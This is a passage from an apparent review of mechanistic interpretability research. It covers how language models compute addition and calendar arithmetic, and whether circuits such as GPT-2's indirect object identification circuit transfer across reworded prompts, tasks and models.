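The restriction to one-token answers also matters because some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into single digits. These models need extra steps to combine the digits before they can use a helix for the full number.

### Addition as a collection of heuristics

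In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic arithmetic operations, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the smaller Llama model, a circuit with a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers had a faithfulness of 0.96. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness.

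Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number leaves a certain remainder on division. Their small contributions add up to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", to distinguish it from both a single coherent algorithm and memorising every sum.

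They classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics of this kind. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts its rule predicted. The ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the relevant prompts, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of important neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

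This account also helps to explain the model's mistakes. The prompts it got wrong had more neurons for relevant heuristics, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less. The heuristics developed gradually during Pythia's training, unlike the abrupt change in grokking, and there was no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even results is a heuristic, but it is also part of a circle with period 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 indicates the answer's rough size, as do the line and the longest period of the helix. The accounts differ on whether the neurons work together in an organised way. If they do, the small networks gave a useful hint about that organisation. Otherwise, networks may learn a tidy algorithm only when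 they are trained on modular addition alone.

Findings about one operation may also carry over poorly to the others. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one, so Nikankin's group treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits.

### How training changes the mechanism

Small networks differ from language models in both size and training data. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training data by training two copies of GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. One copy had been pre-trained on general text, and the other learned addition from scratch.

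The pretrained copy got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, shows that the model used two kinds of features. Low frequencies (long waves) give the approximate size of the answer, and high frequencies (short waves) give its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, the low frequencies give more weight to numbers around 108, and the high frequencies distinguish 108 from its neighbours. Removing the low frequencies from the MLP layers cut accuracy to 36%, with errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the high frequencies from attention cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6.

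The copy trained from scratch reached only 94.44% accuracy and had no high-frequency features. It approximated the answer and was often off by one. The main difference was the number embeddings. GPT-2 small got 54% of sums right when trained from scratch, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings from a pretrained model and initialised the rest of its weights randomly.

That is a problem for the two-stage plan, because someone who trained a network only on ordinary addition and reverse-engineered it perfectly would find an approximate method and miss the features that make the pretrained model accurate. A network trained on modular addition, where answers wrap around, learns features closer to the pretrained model's, even though the task is less natural.

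Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly revise this result in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters from scratch on two versions of addition. When every number was a single token, the features depended on the random starting weights and on the training algorithm, and one run never learned to generalise. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens each, every run developed clear features for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

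Adding numbers that span several tokens involves modular addition. The tokenizer splits a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits each. If the last tokens are 700 and 600, the model has to write 300 and carry 1, so the last token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around. So when researchers use one-token answers for convenience, they can change what a network learns as well as what they can measure.

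Longer sums also produce kinds of error that cannot appear in one-token sums. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes an account of addition in which most errors on ten-digit sums are off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

Fu and colleagues also found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger pattern at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings any better than chance, while it worked well on the transformer's. They prove that a periodic pattern is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed. Finding these patterns in a language model is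 therefore not enough to show that it has the small network's usable features, let alone its algorithm. The interventions by Kantamneni and Tegmark, and by Zhou's group, are much stronger evidence of a match.

### Months, weekdays and hours

If language models use the modular Clock anywhere, they probably use it for calendar questions. "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, and Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model answers by moving around that circle.

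To work out which month is six months after August, the language model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht's group showed this by patching activations between tasks. When they inserted the activations that encode the answer to "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they instead inserted activations from the August question into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and no month became more likely. Across all the month questions, this second intervention produced the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, over 60% of the time. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September.

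The model has a circle of months, but not where it does the calculation. It combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, and a probe could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 contains circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, the same ones as in ordinary addition. The researchers trained probes for these circles on addition alone, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the changes ten times larger than the model's own values, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

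Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form one group for each period, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the right answer on that group's circle. One of the two neurons with period 2 responds when the sum is odd, and the other when both inputs are even.

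This largely reconciles the two accounts of addition. Individual neurons resemble the heuristics that Nikankin's group described, but groups of neurons carry out an organised calculation on circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. However, the evidence covers only one model and one operation, with questions that only count forwards. It also doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February, a step where it often goes wrong. On month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the interventions.

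The findings from small networks carried over only in part. They correctly suggested that a language model might represent numbers as points on circles and add them there. But they led to the wrong prediction for modular addition, the task the small networks were trained on, because Llama handles it with a general addition mechanism and a conversion. A network trained only on modular addition has no general mechanism to reuse. In this case, a study of ordinary addition in Llama would have been a better guide to how it answers questions about months than a complete account of the small network.

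Small networks can also reuse a mechanism if their training favours it. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer that does modular addition both on numbers and on variables that stand for numbers. The transformer uses the same circuit, with the familiar periodic features, for both. A toy task with two related parts may therefore represent a language model's arithmetic better than a task with only one.

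### Simplified accounts and unfamiliar inputs

An explanation of how a small network works may not carry over to another network, and it can also fail within the same network when the inputs change. This second problem is easy to miss in modular addition, where researchers can check every possible input. They can't do that for language, because the possible inputs are unlimited.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested how well the networks predicted closing brackets. The networks were nearly perfect on unseen bracket arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

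The researchers then simplified the second attention layer in ways common in interpretability work. In one, they kept only the few directions in which the vectors that determine attention vary most. In another, they sorted those vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster's average. They put the simplified layer back into the network and checked whether the network's predictions stayed the same. On familiar arrangements, four directions were enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original network. On new arrangements, the original network was still right but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so relying on the simplified version would have meant underestimating the network.

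A third simplification erred the other way, by doing slightly better than the original network on deeper nesting. The original network spreads its attention over several tokens, though most of it falls on the most recent unmatched bracket. The simplification put all the attention on the token that received the most, which otherwise made almost no difference. A researcher relying on the description "attend to the last unmatched bracket" would therefore have expected fewer mistakes than the network makes.

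Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character of Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions again matched the originals less well on unfamiliar input. The gap was larger for predictions that depend on one precise feature, such as which bracket to close, and smaller where many nearby clues point to the same character. This is a problem for research on circuits, which tends to choose tasks that depend on one precise feature.

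These experiments show that a close fit on familiar input is poor evidence of a close fit on new input, even when the researcher trained the network and can inspect every weight. They simplified only particular attention layers, so they don't show that every account of a small network will fail on new input. Fit on new input is easier to test in a small network, because the researcher knows exactly what it was trained on and can construct inputs that differ in a chosen way. With a pretrained language model, it is often hard to tell whether an input is new.

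Studying a small network can show at most that an algorithm is learnable and what evidence of it would look like in a language model. Researchers have to test the language model itself to find out whether it uses that algorithm, because its training data, tokenizer and other tasks all influence which solution it learns. Those experiments need to distinguish the algorithm from others that could solve the same task.

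One such experiment would test whether a language model adds using the Clock or the Pizza. If it finds the last digit of a sum by averaging two points on the circle with period 10, as in the Pizza, its signal for that digit should be weakest when the last digits of the inputs differ by 5, as in 32 + 47. If it uses the Clock, the difference should have no effect. Other periods might compensate in the final answer, so the experiment would need to measure the activations on that circle just after the model combines the two numbers.

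## The same task with reworded prompts

Small networks differ from language models in many ways, so when a finding fails to transfer from one to the other, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause. Rewording a prompt changes far less, and a person would read the new version as the same question. If a circuit no longer explains the model's behaviour after the prompt is reworded, it is very unlikely to explain how the model writes a page of text.

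Much of this work is on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, because the circuit has a stated algorithm that yields predictions about new wordings.

### The IOI circuit, step by step

Wang and colleagues propose a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that leaves Mary. Most of the computation happens at "went", the second "John" and the final "to".

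Previous-token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" use this record to attend to "went". Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. The induction and duplicate-token heads then add a signal at the second "John" that this name has occurred before, and where.

S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final "to", where they read the signal from the second "John" and reduce the name-mover heads' attention to both mentions of John. Name-mover heads attend to earlier names and raise the logits of the names they attend to. With John suppressed, their attention to "Mary" averages 59%. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through each head's output weights. The same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared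 with less than 20% for an average head.

The model also has negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong. Backup name-mover heads do little in the intact model but take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated. An ablation can therefore activate a mechanism that the model was not using.

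Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on. They did not study the MLP layers in detail. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The algorithm therefore describes what the attention heads do, given whatever the MLPs contribute.

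### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

The three steps depend only on the names in the sentence, so they should work for any wording that repeats one of two names and fail when both are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the second prediction in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The first variant inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so both names occur twice. The second adds another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times. The right answer to both is still "Mary". In the first variant, the algorithm discards both names and has nothing left to output. In the second, a version of the algorithm that suppresses the most frequent name would output "John".

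GPT-2 small did worse on these prompts, but it still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" about 89% of the time on the first variant. The isolated circuit did better than the full model. The table gives average logit differences and the ratio that Nainani and colleagues use as their faithfulness score.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
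| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit's high scores are a side effect of the way researchers test circuits. On the original prompts only John is repeated, so Wang and colleagues' search kept the routes from the second "John" to the duplicate-token and induction heads and left out those from other tokens. On the new prompts Mary is repeated too, but ablating everything outside the circuit removes that information. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal about John alone, so they correctly suppress John every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero) divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

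Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. Both new circuits used every head in the original one and added only connections from the extra tokens. The overlap in connections was 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. They see this as evidence that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its list of heads. The algorithm generalises less well, since it predicts failure on prompts that the model mostly gets right. The reuse of the same heads does not explain how the model chooses between the two repeated names in the reworded prompts.

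### The same heads with different inputs

If the heads stay the same and the behaviour changes, the difference may lie in the information that passes between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traces that information separately for each prompt, using a method called ACC++ that needs a single forward pass. When a head attends strongly to a token, ACC++ splits the vectors that the head reads into contributions from earlier components, each along a particular direction. It removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend to that token, and ACC++ then repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

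Franco and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, each with both possible name orders. The name that is the right answer can come first, as in "Mary and John", or second, as in "John and Mary", when John goes on to give the drink. They compared every pair of traces and grouped the similar ones. In GPT-2 small the traces split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. (In Pythia-160M, another small model, the wording mattered more than the order.)

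The two groups of prompts share many signals, but the signals that reach name-mover head 9.9 differ greatly between them. In one traced prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden, where Jack gives someone a basketball. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This cannot work when the answer is the first of the two names, and on those prompts head 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. That may help explain why Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness depends on the order of the names.

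The grouping is better supported than the explanation about parallel pairs. Language models wrote and graded the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted reliably better than chance. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive. Their traces also stop at the MLP layers, so they don't show what caused an MLP to produce a signal.

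Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. Franco and colleagues ran IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The traces grouped first by name order and then by language, and the Spanish and Portuguese traces mixed more than the others. Earlier work had found that models use the same components for IOI in different languages. This result suggests that some of the signals those components receive are language-specific. The link between similar languages and similar circuits is tentative because there were only six pairs of languages to compare.

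Descriptions of individual heads can also be too general. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs experiments on the heads in published circuits and describes what each one does. For one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, the agent's description did not match the label "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also found that several heads in a published circuit for tracking objects in boxes did not consistently do what their label implied.

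### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

IOI might be unusual, so it helps to run the same test on several tasks. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) does this with IOI, addition and two tasks that involve looking something up in the prompt. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model must say what one of the boxes contains. In sequence completion, the prompt repeats a list of names and breaks off before the end, so after "Ann Bob Cal Dee Eve Ann Bob Cal Dee" the model should continue with "Eve".

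They wrote 32 variants of these tasks: 7 for IOI, 17 for entity binding, 5 for addition and 3 for sequence completion. Some variants are more complex, with three people or eight boxes instead of two. Others change the syntax, for example by putting an IOI sentence in the passive or asking for a sum in words. A third kind changes the vocabulary, replacing "Mary" with "Person X" or the boxes' letters with colours.

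Rai and colleagues compared only variants that differ in one of these respects. For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from the other. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, within sampling noise. They did this in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After leaving out tasks that a model could not do, they had 136 pairs.

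| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In about a third of the pairs, either circuit worked for both variants. In GPT-2 small, the model with the best-known IOI circuit, this held for none of the seven IOI pairs.

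When only one circuit transfers, it may contain everything the other variant needs plus extra components, or the two variants may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. The first explanation fits cases like addition in Llama, where a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. Pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the clearest sign of different mechanisms, and there were only seven such pairs.

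Qwen's circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. The prompts have the same form and length and differ only in the position of the correct box. Qwen answers over 96% of questions about the first, fourth and seventh boxes correctly, so the model itself doesn't seem to break down further along the list. Other researchers have found that models combine three mechanisms for entity binding, which may be why position affects the circuit's faithfulness so much.

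The circuits for different positions also diverge gradually as the positions get further apart. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Across all the tasks, though, overlap predicts transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did.

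The results are strong evidence that rewording often matters, but they do not give a failure rate that would apply to other tasks. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, mainly because many of its variants differ only in the number of boxes or the position of the correct one. A circuit also fails the test if its shortfall is only slightly larger than the noise, so the 86 one-way results include an unknown number of near misses. Finally, every circuit has the same share of connections, and a larger circuit might transfer better.

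Sequence completion is the exception, since every circuit transferred in all three models. This is probably because its variants all call for the same operation, which is to find an earlier stretch of the list that matches the most recent names and output whatever came next. In the easiest variant, matching the last name is enough. In the harder ones, the last name has appeared before with two different successors, so the model has to match the last two or three names to know which is right. This makes the search harder but doesn't give the model another way to do it, whereas in entity binding or IOI a change of order can add a new cue, such as being second in a pair. The sequence test was also easier to pass because Rai and colleagues changed only the length of the match, not the kind of list, so its variants are more alike than those of the other tasks.

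Circuits vary less from prompt to prompt when they are described coarsely, as heads and MLP layers rather than individual neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked at 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models. For each prompt, they took the 10% of heads and MLP layers that mattered most. They then made a task circuit from the components selected for at least half the prompts. In the median case, the task circuit covered 89% of the components selected for a single prompt. When they repeated the analysis with individual neurons, it covered only 4%.

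The 89% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because ablating the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Many of the components that recur from prompt to prompt are therefore necessary for almost any task. Li and Subramani also repeated the search with a second method of scoring components. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits the first method found for two different tasks. So when two studies report different circuits for reworded prompts, part of the difference may come from their methods.

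### Why a faithful circuit may contain several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also tested prompts that they knew called for different mechanisms. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers, treated the mixture as one task, and searched for a single circuit in Llama. They then compared this circuit with the circuit for each task alone.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
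|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit explains the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as the specialised one. The connections in the mixed circuit show that Llama uses different methods to add numbers and to look things up in boxes, although the last row alone might suggest that it uses the same one. Of these connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Other pairs of tasks, the other two models and other search methods gave similar results.

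Faithfulness only tests whether the circuit's parts are enough to produce the answer, not whether each prompt uses all of those parts or uses them in the same way. If two mechanisms fit within the permitted number of connections, a circuit that contains both will pass on both kinds of prompt, so passing doesn't show whether the prompts share one mechanism or use separate ones.

Checking that every part of the circuit is needed would not settle the question either. Removing the addition connections or the entity-binding connections would lower the average score on the mixture, so both sets would pass, even though each matters for only half the prompts.

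Researchers routinely mix differently worded prompts when studying a single task. The templates used to find the IOI circuit include both name orders, and Franco and colleagues' traces suggest that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently. If so, the published circuit may combine two mechanisms for finding the right name. Its faithfulness of 87% is equally compatible with one mechanism or two.

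### Grouping prompts before the search

One remedy is to group the prompts by mechanism and then find a separate circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues use a standard method to estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt. They keep the connections that account for 99% of the total contribution, compress the resulting pattern to 20 numbers, and group prompts with similar numbers. They then run the usual circuit search on each group. The method doesn't use task or variant labels.

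The method sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits for the sequence groups had high faithfulness on sequences and almost none on IOI, and the reverse was true of the IOI groups. When Rai and colleagues divided the prompts at random instead, each circuit worked about equally well on both tasks.

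The results were weaker within a single task. Rai and colleagues started with the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred, and they specified the number of groups. The method put all the IOI prompts, and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts, in groups dominated by one variant. But the circuits for those groups divided the prompts clearly in only four of the seven cases, and random grouping also produced a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by contribution was not consistently better than random grouping.

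The method therefore works best when the mechanisms differ greatly, which is also when a researcher would be most likely to notice the difference without help. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and what to do with a group that has no description a person can understand. For a behaviour with many mechanisms, researchers could end up with a long list of circuits without knowing which prompts each one applies to.

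### Explaining one prompt at a time

More radically, *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the connections that explain a model's answer to one particular prompt, instead of a circuit for the whole task. This avoids mixing mechanisms from different prompts, and it also works for questions that don't fit a template.

The usual faithfulness score is unstable on single prompts, so Wu and Barez use one that penalises a circuit equally for exceeding the model's result and for falling short of it:

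1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1)

The symbols mean the same as in the usual formula, and m(∅) is the model's result on the altered twin. If the model scores 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the twin, a circuit that scores 3 gets 0.875 under both formulas. A circuit that scores 5 also gets 0.875 here, but would get 1.125 under the usual formula. This score would penalise the extra strength that S2 hacking gave the IOI circuit.

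Finding a circuit is also harder with one prompt, because there is no averaging over a dataset to dilute connections that look important by accident. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, circuits found on single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on that dataset.

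Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes works for the original prompt when the prompt's own circuit fails. They generated nine paraphrases of each prompt, found a circuit for each of the ten versions, and kept the one that scored best on the original. (For IOI, they used other prompts from the dataset instead of paraphrases.) On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored about 0.6 on average. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about half of the connections to score as well.

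This result is encouraging for questions much more varied than IOI, although the answer is still one letter. The weakness is that choosing the best of ten circuits by its score on a single answer favours circuits that happen to produce the right number, whether or not they work as the model does. Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence against this worry. For one randomly chosen IOI prompt, the circuits from all the versions and the circuit for the whole task shared 66 of their 500 connections. In a separate test on 32 sentences where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they removed gender-related features identified from the best and the worst circuit for each sentence. Using the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst, so the score does help identify relevant features, at least for that behaviour.

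An explanation of how a model handles one prompt is meant to cover only that prompt, so in a sense it doesn't fail if it doesn't transfer to others. To learn how a model answers medical questions, someone would have to compare the circuits for many prompts and look for what they share, which brings back the problem of grouping.

### Requiring a circuit to survive paraphrase

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and builds rewording into the search. It uses five paraphrases of each prompt and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how small changes to the model's weights would affect its performance on that wording. Averaging the five gradients tends to cancel out effects peculiar to one wording. The method then finds the directions that the averaged gradients share across 100 prompts, and ranks heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute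 to those directions. It doesn't need altered twin prompts, which are hard to write for prompts that don't follow a template.

In their measurements, the gradients of two paraphrases of the same IOI prompt were on average 57% as far apart as the averaged gradients of two different prompts. The figure was 13% for one version of subject–verb agreement. It was 81% for a task about the colours of objects, so by this measure two wordings of the same colour question differed almost as much as two separate questions.

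In GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belong to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. A standard patching-based method does equally well, so the gain is in convenience more than accuracy. On other tasks, the method performs about as well as its rivals or better. Zhang and colleagues have tried it only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their main tests measure whether the top-ranked heads affect the answer, not whether a circuit found on one set of paraphrases works on another.

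Averaging over paraphrases assumes that they share a mechanism, and Rai and colleagues' experiments show how that assumption can fail. If one wording leads the model to use position in a pair and another leads it to use a vaguer cue, the average may keep the name movers that both rely on but lose the heads that determine where the name movers attend. It may also combine both sets of these heads into what looks like one circuit. A researcher could check for this by finding a circuit for each wording separately and testing it on the other wordings. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce noise if the circuits transfer in both directions; otherwise, the prompts need separate explanations.

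## The same task in other models, and other tasks in the same model

Heads can't be matched across models by number, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two models have the same architecture and training text and differ only in their random starting weights, there is no reason to expect head 9.9 to do the same job in both. So before looking for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in another model, a researcher has to decide what would count as finding it.

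### What can match between two models

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways that parts of two models can correspond. The correspondence is functional if the parts do the same job, wherever they are. It is developmental if they appear at a similar point in training, and positional if they sit at a similar depth. It is relational if they connect to other parts in the same way, as induction heads in different models all depend on previous-token heads. It is configurational if they occupy similar regions, or form similar shapes, in the space of weights or activations. Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same and the other four as further evidence.

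Two models can match in one of these ways and not in another. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of models of many sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. He studied four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each that started from different random weights. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the copies together explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more specialised.

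The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, and their position showed little agreement across model sizes. This is close to the easiest case for a finding to carry over between models, since nearly any language model benefits from knowing the previous token and these models share a design and training data. Trott measured only attention, so the study doesn't show that the heads serve the same function.

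*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) did test function. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories mixed with a recall task, in which the text gives a secret code word and later asks for it. All six copies learned the task, but different heads stood out in each. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, four heads in the last two layers stood out, but ablating the heads at the same four first-layer positions lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the later heads. That copy apparently used both sets, and it was better at recalling the code word when it was further back and the text contained distractions. So random starting weights can affect both where a mechanism forms and how well it handles harder prompts.

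### The same steps with different heads

Copies of a model may use different heads to carry out the same procedure. Tigges and colleagues tested this by tracking circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model stayed as good at IOI because other heads took over.

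To check whether the procedure had changed too, they measured how much of each step depended on the heads that are supposed to perform it. For the last step, they ablated the heads that raise the right name's logit or lower the wrong one's, and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that feeds directly into the logits. This ratio was above 70%, and the ratios for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. None of them changed sharply when individual heads swapped roles, and larger models gave similar results.

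The circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Pythia has counterparts to GPT-2 small's negative name movers, but they help produce the right answer because they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name.

This is good evidence that one algorithm for IOI persists through training and across sizes of Pythia. It doesn't show that models trained on other text would learn the same one. Tigges and colleagues studied three other tasks, but they checked the algorithm at each stage of training only for IOI. They also warn that harder tasks may allow more solutions, and so more variation between models.

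### Using one circuit to predict another

If a circuit has transferred, it should let researchers predict something they haven't yet observed. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used the IOI circuit to make such predictions. They first looked for it in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small, and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described. Here too, the negative name mover lowered the repeated name's score, and it was the most important single head for the task.

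They then studied the Colored Objects task. After one worked example, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Both tasks involve noticing a repeated word and copying one of a few candidates from earlier in the text, though they look unrelated on the surface. Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each step of each task and found that 25 of the 32 heads, or 78%, belonged to both circuits. The two tasks shared most of the heads that detected the repetition and most of the heads that copied the answer.

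The circuits differ in their middle steps. In IOI, S-inhibition heads reduce the copying heads' attention to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads pass the copying heads information about which object the question is about. The S-inhibition heads are active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours, so they don't help the model choose.

The researchers then tried to correct the model's mistakes by forcing three S-inhibition heads and the negative name mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new errors. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit, although the researchers had not altered those heads directly.

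The jump in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours to suppress. The negative name mover makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. Doing only that raised accuracy to 78.1%. The S-inhibition heads are better evidence. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, mostly through its effect on the copying heads. Here the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, as we would expect if models reuse general-purpose parts.

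The 78% overlap isn't typical of pairs of tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they had already noticed its resemblance to IOI. In the task of completing a war's end year, only 3 of the 18 components were also in the IOI circuit. In the task of naming a country's capital, 4 of the 16 were, and all four were copying heads. These low figures suggest that the 78% reflects more than a set of heads used in every task.

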